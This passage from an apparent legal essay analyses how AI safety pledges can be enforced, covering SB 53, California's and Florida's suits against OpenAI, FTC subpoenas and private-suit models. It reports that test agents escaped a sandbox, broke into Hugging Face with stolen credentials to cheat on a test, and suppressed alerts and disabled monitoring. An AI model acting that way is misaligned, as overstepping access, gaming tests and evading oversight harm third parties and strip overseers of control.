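Only the last change made the bill broader. Removing the audits may matter more than cutting the maximum penalty by $9 million, since a developer pays nothing if nobody learns of the violation. An auditor could have checked OpenAI's internal records and reported whether it had the required safeguards, while The Midas Project had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

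Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, still opposed the amended bill. The governor might not have signed SB 53 if it had set a higher maximum penalty, though the Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0.

### The developer can rewrite its framework

Johnston called the possible violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A developer can choose its own safety plan and change it at any time, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification.

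The 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework could cause trouble in the hypothetical case. Suppose managers remove the biological weapons test from the framework on 10 January, release the model on 1 February, and publish the new framework on 8 February. They seem to have met the deadline, although the public learned of the change a week after the release. The attorney general would want internal records proving that the company changed the framework before it skipped the test.

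OpenAI did not take this precaution. Its system card says the company had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said OpenAI should have either admitted it had not followed its plan or updated the plan before the release.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new document for complying with California and EU law (OpenAI, 2026). It states that it is the framework SB 53 requires. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and includes practices that go beyond the company's legal duties. It is unclear which document served as the SB 53 framework in February, and the answer could decide the GPT-5.3-Codex case.

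Since May, OpenAI can argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework does not by itself violate SB 53. In the new document's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises measures "appropriate" to a model's risks but does not repeat the disputed requirement for internal use. The attorney general could still cite the new document's statement that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", or argue that OpenAI made misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. Either case looks harder to win than one about a skipped step in the official framework.

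This gives developers a reason to be vague. A company can owe $1 million for skipping a specific test it promised, but is much safer from a lawsuit if it promised only to take appropriate steps. Publishing a weak framework may hurt a company's reputation, but SB 53 doesn't penalise it if the framework covers the required subjects.

### Could a private plaintiff borrow SB 53?

The Midas Project can send its evidence to the attorney general but can't make him sue. To sue on its own, it would probably have to use California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of breaking a federal law on the disclosure of account fees. Congress had repealed the part of that law that let customers sue. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue under the UCL because they were enforcing the UCL's ban on unlawful practices and seeking the UCL's more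 limited remedies.

SB 53's wording leaves room for the same argument. Under the law, a civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". A private UCL plaintiff would seek an injunction, not a penalty, and that sentence doesn't address who may seek an injunction. California's consumer privacy law expressly bars people from using its violations as the basis for private suits under other laws, but SB 53's enforcement section has no such provision.

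A developer would answer that the word "only" shows what the legislature wanted. SB 53 gives whistleblowers a right to sue, which suggests that legislators considered private lawsuits and chose not to allow them for a broken framework. *Rose* also relied partly on Congress having deliberately left room for state laws on the same subject. The developer could also cite *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that private people could not sue under a law against unfair insurance practices. Plaintiffs can't avoid that ruling merely by relabelling the same claim as a UCL claim.

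The private plaintiff seems to have the better argument, because the California Supreme Court has said that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim. SB 53's sentence about who may recover a penalty doesn't clearly do that. But SB 53 is new, and a judge who thought the legislature had struck a careful compromise could easily decide the other way.

A private plaintiff would also have to show the loss of money or property that the UCL requires, which is difficult when the missing safeguard protects against risks from a model's use inside OpenAI. A subscriber would have received the same coding tool if the safeguard had been in place. A watchdog that had diverted staff to investigate the breach would be better placed to show a loss.

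If a private plaintiff won and the judge ordered OpenAI to follow its framework, OpenAI could remove the disputed requirement, publish a justification, and comply by following the weaker version. The judge might forbid this for a particular model, but SB 53 gives little basis for making a company keep a promise indefinitely. The order would be more useful just before a release, when the company may not want to be seen weakening its safeguards.

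### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators also started with much larger penalties. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act they passed in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). After negotiations with the governor, the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million. The attorney general will still enforce the act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

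A developer that repeatedly breaks its promises would risk a larger penalty in New York than in California, but New York's $3 million penalty is less than two hours' revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Neither law requires an independent audit.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to the company's records could find out which safeguards were in place and how widely staff were using the model. The parties would then be left to argue about what the framework required. But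 a yearly audit could come months after the release, and the auditor might accept the company's reading of its own rules.

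## California's attorney general sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears to have taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex, but he sued OpenAI after its agents broke into another company. He filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, four days after the nonprofits sued there. It appears to be the first suit by a US state over the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta doesn't have to show that California lost anything, and he argues in part that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

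### The break-in and the investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test on experimental models in a sandbox that should have had no access to the open internet. Agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI said the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, and found it, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

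OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The company says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were already outside the sandbox and misusing other people's computers.

By early September Bonta had opened a formal investigation, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he called the matter "a top priority" at a conference on 30 September. OpenAI then admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it would not give details of every incident, and Bonta complains that he got little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

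Even so, Bonta had OpenAI's own count of its failures before he filed, and private plaintiffs rarely have anything like that.

### What Bonta alleges

The 31-page complaint alleges that the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, broke the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and that their conduct is a public nuisance.

Most of the safety statements that Bonta calls misleading are about how OpenAI runs its tests. He says the company assured the public that it kept experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, monitored them robustly, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during testing and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company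 had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

He alleges that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or entered databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health records, and that they gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. He also fears future attacks on power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

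Bonta wants the court to end the nuisance, order OpenAI to change its practices, and impose civil penalties. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the risky practices, Boone reports. Barmann says he is seeking "monetary damages" too, but the complaint's title page doesn't list them. It doesn't list restitution either, though the title page of Bonta's suit against Hyundai and Kia does (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*). Leaving out restitution makes some sense, because OpenAI's customers did not pay for the experimental models that escaped.

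SB 53 is missing from the title page too, and the main news reports don't mention it. Bonta could still rely on it through the UCL, but he would have trouble proving that OpenAI broke the vaguer framework it adopted in May. Misleading statements about sandboxes are probably easier to prove.

OpenAI has so far responded mainly through the press. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated with Bonta's office.

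The objection that OpenAI is being singled out has some basis. Two of the incidents that Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits cite, the false police tip in Philadelphia and the paywall in Georgia, involved Anthropic's models. But a defendant usually can't escape liability by showing that others did the same thing. The argument is stronger against the injunction, since an order that slows only OpenAI leaves other developers' agents as dangerous as before.

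### Why the state needs no loss

Bonta does not have to show lost money or property under the UCL, because the statute separately authorises the attorney general and certain local prosecutors to sue in the name of the people of California. The reasoning is the same as in criminal law, where a prosecutor can charge a drunk driver who hit nobody because the state enforces the rule on behalf of everyone it protects.

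Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but he doesn't have to find a customer whom OpenAI deceived or prove that anyone relied on the statements.

The state also avoids the problem the *Clapper* plaintiffs had over money they spent on precautions. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves against OpenAI's experiments. He can cite that cost to explain why the conduct is wrong without claiming that the state has paid any of it.

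### How the counting changes the penalty

The UCL allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, but the legislature never defined what counts as one violation, so judges choose a counting method that suits the case. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a California appeals court upheld $6.8 million in penalties against an online shop for misleading price comparisons. The trial judge had counted violations by the day. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), another panel upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures and package inserts, and imposed $1,250 for each.

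Suppose OpenAI posted one misleading assurance about its sandboxes and left it online for a year, and a million Californians read it. The maximum penalty depends almost entirely on the method:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole course of conduct | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each day the assurance stayed online | 365 | $912,500 |
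| Each Californian who read it | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

A judge would be very unlikely to award the last figure. She must consider the defendant's wealth and how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. She is also limited by the constitutional ban on excessive fines. At $5 per reader, the total would be $5 million.

For a single skipped test, the UCL penalty is much smaller than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, which Bonta would need 400 UCL violations to reach. Larger UCL totals come from counting violations by the number of readers, so they depend on how widely a company advertised its safety, not on how dangerous its conduct was. A developer might owe millions for slightly exaggerating its precautions on a popular website but only a few thousand dollars for quietly running a reckless experiment.

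Taking away profits could work better. Since 2024, a California statute has let the attorney general ask for this in UCL cases, which private plaintiffs can't do after *Korea Supply*. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would leave the hypothetical developer with nearly all of its gain from skipping the test, while an order to surrender the gain would take all of it. The judge could set the amount without estimating the chance of a disaster, but would need to know what the company earned because of the violation. That could be very hard to work out in OpenAI's case, because the models that escaped were experimental.

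### A danger to the community

In California, a public nuisance is something that harms the health of a whole community or a considerable number of people, or interferes with their use of property or comfortable enjoyment of life. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The state can sue to stop a public nuisance on everyone's behalf without showing the special injury that a private person must show.

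The remedy is abatement, which means removing the danger. It aims to prevent future harm, so it suits a danger that has not yet hurt most of the people it threatens. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier. A judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing lead hazards. The appeals court upheld the companies' liability but limited the fund to homes built before 1951. The local governments did not have to identify each child whom the paint had poisoned, because the remedy was meant to protect children who were still healthy.

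The appeals court required proof that the companies had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. Bonta can try to meet that requirement with his claim that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The nonprofits' case also uses a developer's public warnings as evidence against the developer.

Other courts dislike using nuisance law this way. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought nuisance law should not regulate the sale of lawful products. OpenAI could cite that case, though it doesn't bind a California judge. But Bonta's claim looks more traditional than the opioid claim or Hunt's claim about ChatGPT, because it doesn't involve a customer misusing a product. The agents got off OpenAI's premises and damaged other people's security, rather like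 a neighbour's dogs that keep getting through the fence.

The claim is weaker as a way of controlling AI development generally. If OpenAI fixes the safeguards that contain its models during testing, a judge may see no remaining nuisance, even if the models are getting more dangerous. The judge would also have to decide what "adequate" safeguards are, because the standard is vague.

### How far this is a case before harm

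The attack on Hugging Face breached the company's systems, so the harm is already complete, and the company could probably sue for the cost of repairs. It may not want to, because Nvidia, which bought it in September for roughly $13 billion, sells chips to AI developers, but the state has no such reason to avoid suing.

The catastrophe has not happened, though. Cheng writes that the attack did "no serious damage". Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. So his case uses a modest injury as evidence that a much worse one may follow.

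This is better evidence than the expert guesses a bystander would have to rely on, because 80 incidents are enough to support simple statistics. Suppose none of the 80 did serious damage. If each escape had a 3.7 percent chance of doing such damage, the chance of getting through 80 without any would be 0.963⁸⁰, or about 5 percent. That makes a risk much above 3.7 percent per escape unlikely, but the risk could still be 2 or 3 percent, or close to zero. At 2 percent, another 80 escapes would have about a four in five chance of causing serious damage. The calculation treats the incidents as independent and future agents as no more capable than past ones, which is surely too optimistic. OpenAI has also not told Bonta enough to confirm that the 80 were harmless.

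Bonta probably had legal grounds to sue in June, before the attack, based on the assurances alone. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, accused Nike of lying in press releases and letters about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. He didn't claim to have lost anything, which Proposition 64 later required of private plaintiffs but not of the attorney general. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection, even though they described how it made its shoes rather than the shoes themselves. Statements about how OpenAI tests its models seem similar.

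Bonta would still have to distinguish a false statement from a broken promise. If a company says "We monitor every test" and nobody is monitoring, the statement is false the day the company publishes it. "We will test every model" may be sincere when made, and skipping a test a year later doesn't make it a lie. Many safety pledges are promises about the future, so Bonta would often need to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or went on advertising it after breaking it.

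OpenAI has also made promises directly to the state. Bonta helped clear its restructuring in 2025, and in return OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including having an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI broke one of these commitments, Bonta would not have to argue about whether a public announcement created a duty, or to whom OpenAI owed it. Bonta doesn't mention the agreement on the title page of his complaint, perhaps because OpenAI kept to its terms.

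In June, however, the bigger obstacles would have been practical. Bonta did not know about the escapes, and OpenAI says it did not either. A suit over statements alone would also have had a limited remedy, since OpenAI could have ended the deception by deleting the assurances without changing the sandboxes. The nuisance claim is meant to cover the testing itself, and the attack makes that claim much stronger.

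### Florida's suit and the compute pledge

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI five and a half months earlier, on 1 June 2026. He filed in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint runs more than 80 pages and brings ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

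Most of the complaint is about harm that has already happened. Action News Jax reports that it describes two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek help, and that it had cooperated with the police.

But Florida also alleges that OpenAI gave safety research 1 to 2 percent of its computing power instead of the 20 percent it had promised, according to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*. Subscribers and bystanders have no good way to value that broken pledge, but the state can use it as evidence of deception without estimating how much safer anyone would have been had OpenAI kept it. The Florida Attorney General relies on a power to enforce the state's deceptive practices law in the public interest. As in California, the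 state doesn't need to have suffered a loss itself to use that power.

Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times California's maximum. "Wilful" includes cases in which the company should have known its conduct was deceptive, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. As in California, though, the total depends on how violations are counted. If announcing the compute pledge was one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $10,000.

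Unlike Bonta, Uthmeier also wants damages on behalf of Floridians, so he has to prove actual losses. The compute pledge won't help him much with that, and evidence about the shootings will help far more. Combining the two could make the pledge look like a side issue in a case about a dangerous chatbot. The pledge may be most useful as evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew the company's budget didn't match its cautious public image.

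### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

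To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it mattered to their choices. It does not have to show that anyone was injured. If a developer advertised that it tests every model for biological weapons risks and then skipped the test, the FTC could act the next day, even if there was no evidence that the model was dangerous.

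The hardest part of an FTC case may be showing that the claim mattered to buyers. The agency normally presumes that express claims and claims about safety do. But a car buyer who cares whether the brakes work is thinking about her own safety, while someone choosing a chatbot to write emails may not care how its maker runs its sandboxes. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had made its safety record a selling point.

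The agency can also act against "unfair" practices, which include those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Because the injury need only be likely, the agency can act before harm occurs, but its orders must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the agency had ordered a medical testing company to set up a reasonable data security programme after a file of patient records leaked. A federal appeals court cancelled the order because it did not specify clearly enough what LabMD had to do. An order to use "adequate safeguards" when testing AI would have the same defect, but a court would probably uphold an order to run the specific test a company had promised.

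The FTC's larger weakness is that it usually can't collect a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled with the agency over broken privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. A developer that breaks a safety pledge once may therefore pay the FTC nothing, although a second breach could be extremely expensive. This system is reasonable for privacy, where a first breach is seldom fatal, but it may be less suitable for AI safety.

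### What can go wrong with official enforcement

Officials choose which breaches to pursue. The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim and months of press coverage, unlike the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A cancelled test with no visible consequences has neither, so officials may ignore early breaches, even though those are the cases where not having to prove a loss helps them most.

They are also short of staff. Bonta's complaint names eight of his lawyers, who will face a company able to hire several large law firms. Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints contain large identical passages because the states share the same counsel. Sharing counsel saves money, but those suits are about harm to children and other chatbot users, and they don't give any state more staff who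 can judge whether a sandbox was secure.

Politics affects which cases officials bring and whether their orders last. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. California elects its attorney general, and many of the companies he would have to sue are large local employers. But Bonta is a Democrat and Uthmeier is a Republican, so suing OpenAI seems to appeal to both parties at the moment.

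Most government cases that survive the early stages end in a settlement. A settlement can improve safety if the company agrees to an outside audit, which a judge might hesitate to order. But the public has little say in the terms, the company often admits nothing, and the next plaintiff gets no ruling to rely on. In the lead paint case, the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, about a quarter of the amount originally ordered.

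That case had begun in 2000. California sued Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh in 2016 and won at trial in 2020, and the appeals court upheld most of the penalty in 2022. Such delays matter more for AI models, which developers replace within a year or two, than for a product that stays the same. OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and more than ten weeks before Bonta sued. Unless he gets a preliminary injunction, the company may train and retire several more models before a judge decides whether it tested the July models safely.

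## Proposals to let private parties sue without a personal loss

A legislature could let private parties enforce a safety pledge when officials ignore a breach, but AI laws seldom do this. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, points out that a government agency can have a duty that the people affected cannot invoke. Colorado's replacement AI law gives consumers rights, including human review, but only the attorney general can enforce them. Privacy, pollution and fraud laws let private parties sue over violations in several ways, but few AI proposals apply these approaches to a pledge broken before anyone is hurt.

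### A fixed sum for each person

A private right of action is a legal right that lets private parties sue when someone violates a statute. The statute can also set the damages, so that plaintiffs don't have to prove how much they lost. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), for example, sets damages of $1,000 when a company negligently collects someone's fingerprints without the required notice and consent. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

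A similar AI law could require a developer that skips a promised test to pay each subscriber $100. Subscribers wouldn't need a survey showing how much less an untested chatbot is worth. The law could also cover bystanders. Paying every American $1 would cost the developer $340 million, slightly more than the $300 million in expected harm from cancelling the biological weapons test. But legislators would have to choose the amount without knowing the risk any better than a judge does, and if the amount were flat, a developer would owe as much for late paperwork as for a cancelled test.

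A federal court would probably still dismiss the bystander's suit, because *Spokeo* and *TransUnion* require a concrete injury whatever the statute says. A subscriber who can show that she overpaid, but not by how much, could collect the $100.

Proposals for AI don't go as far as the $100 law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's plan of December 2025 would let people sue in federal court when a company trains AI on their personal data without consent. CFO Dive reports that the plan includes statutory damages, but it covers privacy, which courts have long protected, not safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would allow private suits, including class actions, against frontier developers. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and one of its stated purposes is to give a remedy to "persons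 suffering such harm". Survivors of an attack could use it, but nobody could sue under it over a cancelled safety test before harm occurred.

### Why a state court might hear the bystander

Article III doesn't bind state courts, and some states let the legislature dispense with injury altogether.

In *Committee to Elect Dan Forest v. Employees Political Action Committee* (2021), a union's political committee ran a television advertisement in North Carolina without a picture the law required. The candidate it opposed won the election, then sued for the damages set by statute. The North Carolina Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the state constitution doesn't require an injury in fact when a statute gives someone the right to sue.

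Texas is more restrictive about who can sue. Its 2021 abortion law offered at least $10,000 to anyone who successfully sued a person for performing or assisting a banned abortion. But in 2022 a San Antonio judge dismissed a suit against a doctor because the plaintiff had no connection to the abortion and had suffered no harm. A legislature that wants to let bystanders sue over AI pledges therefore needs to check its state's constitution first.

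### Citizen suits and the missing river

A citizen suit is a lawsuit that a statute lets private persons bring to enforce a public law. The plaintiff asks for an injunction or for civil penalties, which go to the government, and doesn't collect damages.

The leading case is *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, and had a permit to discharge treated water into the North Tyger River. It exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The Clean Water Act let people with an affected interest sue after giving the company and officials 60 days' notice. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Laidlaw responded to the notice by asking the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period.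 A judge found that the state had not pursued the case diligently and let the environmental groups' suit continue.

The judge later found that the violations had caused no demonstrated harm to the environment. The Supreme Court still held 7–2 that the groups had standing, because standing depended on injury to the plaintiffs, not to the river. One member, Kenneth Lee Curtis, lived half a mile from the plant and said he would like to fish and swim in the river again but feared the pollution. The Court thought such reasonable concerns had directly affected how members used the river. Justice Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that Curtis had not visited the river since childhood and had admitted that pollution wasn't why he stopped.

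Laidlaw also argued that penalties paid to the US Treasury did nothing for Curtis. The Court answered that a penalty can discourage a company from continuing its violations, which would help him. The penalty was $405,800, or 37 percent of the $1,092,581 Laidlaw gained by breaking its mercury limit, but the trial judge expected the company to pay the groups' legal fees too.

A plaintiff suing over a broken AI safety pledge needs an equivalent of the river. The bystander who fears a pandemic doesn't have a good one, because she can't avoid the danger and may not have changed anything in her life. A shared computer service would be closer. Suppose a programmer used to publish her work on Hugging Face but stopped because a developer's AI agents kept escaping from their tests and breaking into similar sites. She has given up something she used, for a reason she can explain, and an order to contain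 the agents would let her return.

*Clapper* makes even her case uncertain. In that case, the Supreme Court distinguished *Laidlaw* because nobody disputed that the company was discharging pollutants into the river, so the only question was whether people were reasonable to avoid it. The programmer would need evidence that agents are still escaping, not just that a promised safeguard is missing. It is odd for a rule to favour her over the bystander, who fears death, when she merely misses a website.

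In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Court held that private plaintiffs can't seek penalties for violations that are entirely in the past. The manufacturer in that case had failed for years to file reports on its hazardous chemicals, but filed them after receiving notice of a citizen suit. If an AI statute only required testing before release, the violation might be over on release day. But every day of sales would be a new violation if the statute banned offering an untested model. The developer could still end the case by running the test during the notice period, but the public would then at least have the test.

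AI bills that use this model are hard to find, but California has a similar law for chemicals. Under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, anyone acting "in the public interest" can sue a business that fails to warn people about certain toxic substances. The plaintiff must give 60 days' notice and, in a case about warnings, consult an expert beforehand. She doesn't need to show an injury in a California court, and she keeps a quarter of the penalty. If SB 53 had a similar section, the Midas Project could have sued OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex without claiming that the missing safeguard had taken up any staff time.

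### Suing on the government's injury

In a qui tam suit, a private person, called a relator, sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Most American qui tam suits use the federal False Claims Act of 1863, which punishes people who cheat the government out of money. Jonathan Stevens used it to accuse his former employer, a Vermont state agency, of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects.

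Stevens had lost nothing himself. Justice Antonin Scalia (2000) wrote in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* that the reward alone didn't give Stevens standing, since someone who bets on a lawsuit also has a stake in it. But Stevens did have standing, because the statute had in effect assigned him part of the government's claim for damages, and a person who is assigned a claim can sue over the original holder's injury. Scalia also cited the history of such suits, which English informers had brought for centuries and the first Congress had allowed in several laws. Stevens still lost, because the statute doesn't let a private person sue a state.

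A private person who sues on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act generally gets 15 to 25 percent of the money if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. Suppose a federal agency pays $10 million for a model on condition that the developer tests it for hacking ability, and the developer falsely certifies that it did. An employee who knows the certification is false could already sue under existing law. If the judge treated the whole price as lost and tripled it, the award would be $30 million, and the employee could receive up to $9 million. The developer would reply that the agency got a working model and lost much less. A pledge on a website wouldn't be enough, because the act covers only false claims that affect government money or property.

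Congress could write a broader law that sets a fine for breaking a safety framework and gives a share to whoever sues. A 2010 patent ruling suggests that a federal court might accept such a suit even if the government had lost no money. Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, sued Brooks Brothers for selling bow ties marked with expired patents. The federal appeals court for patents held that breaking a federal law injures the government's sovereignty, and that Stauffer could sue over that injury because the statute had assigned him part of the government's claim (Morgan Lewis' *Standing Delivered*). The statute gave the government half the recovery (Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Rules in Favor of Broad Standing*) and had already led to a wave of suits. Congress ended most of them in 2011 by letting only the government seek the fine.

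Some forum writers propose much larger rewards. *Fine-Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent* adapts an idea from the economist Robin Hanson and proposes fining people for dangerous AI work and paying the money to whoever turns them in. It suggests that very high bounties might lead people to bring in offenders from abroad, which seems more a reason for caution than an advantage. *Foom Liability* suggests penalties of roughly $10 billion when an AI system starts gaining power but is shut down without clear harm to anyone. A relator entitled to a quarter of that would receive $2.5 billion. Few employees would keep quiet for long, but some might be tempted to let a small breach grow into a large one before reporting it.

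### Zafirov and the president's power

Qui tam suits raise a constitutional problem besides standing. Article II gives executive power to the president, and the Supreme Court left open in *Stevens* whether Congress may let private people use some of it.

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer in 2019, alleging Medicare fraud. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the case, reasoning that a relator such as Zafirov is an officer of the United States, and that the Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint such officers. This was the only decision to strike down the False Claims Act's qui tam rules on constitutional grounds, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

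The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that a relator isn't an officer because her role is personal and ends with the case. It sent two other arguments back to the lower court: that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that it makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the broader Article II question. Qui tam suits remain available for now, but if Congress created one for AI, the courts might strike it down.

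The best defence of qui tam suits is that the government keeps control of them. On 13 November 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Judge Don Willett upheld the dismissal of a suit about the integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had first declined to join the case, then stepped in to end it, partly because the suit conflicted with federal health policy. The government's power to end qui tam suits also makes them less useful when officials don't want a pledge enforced. An administration that wanted American developers to move faster could end a suit over a skipped test for a similar reason.

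Article II doesn't bind the states, so a state could pass its own qui tam law for AI frameworks. Its relators should probably sue in state court, because a federal court might find that they lack standing. In *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a California law that lets workers collect penalties for the state. The court thought the law differed too much from traditional qui tam suits to give a worker standing over violations that hadn't affected him.

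### A pledge that names its enforcer

A developer could also create a right to sue by contract. For example, it could agree to pay a named nonprofit a fixed sum if it releases a model without the promised biological weapons test. The nonprofit could sue to collect the sum without having to put a dollar value on anyone's safety.

The sum must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If launching early is worth $100 million and the nonprofit would discover only half of all breaches, the sum must exceed $200 million. But American courts generally enforce a fixed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and refuse if it is a punishment. Courts give more leeway when losses are hard to prove, and lost safety is hard to measure, but that leeway isn't enough if the nonprofit itself would lose almost nothing.

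English law might be more favorable to such a claim. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver who overstayed in a free car park objected to an £85 charge because the operator had lost nothing. The UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in making people leave on time and the amount was not out of proportion to that interest. A nonprofit set up to reduce AI risk could claim a similar interest in the test, but $200 million would be much harder to defend than £85.

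A federal court would probably accept the nonprofit's standing if the contract was valid, because an unpaid $200 million debt is an ordinary financial loss. Breach alone may not be enough, as the federal appeals court in Chicago held in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), a case about a hospital's patient records. The contract could also send disputes to an arbitrator, whom Article III doesn't bind.

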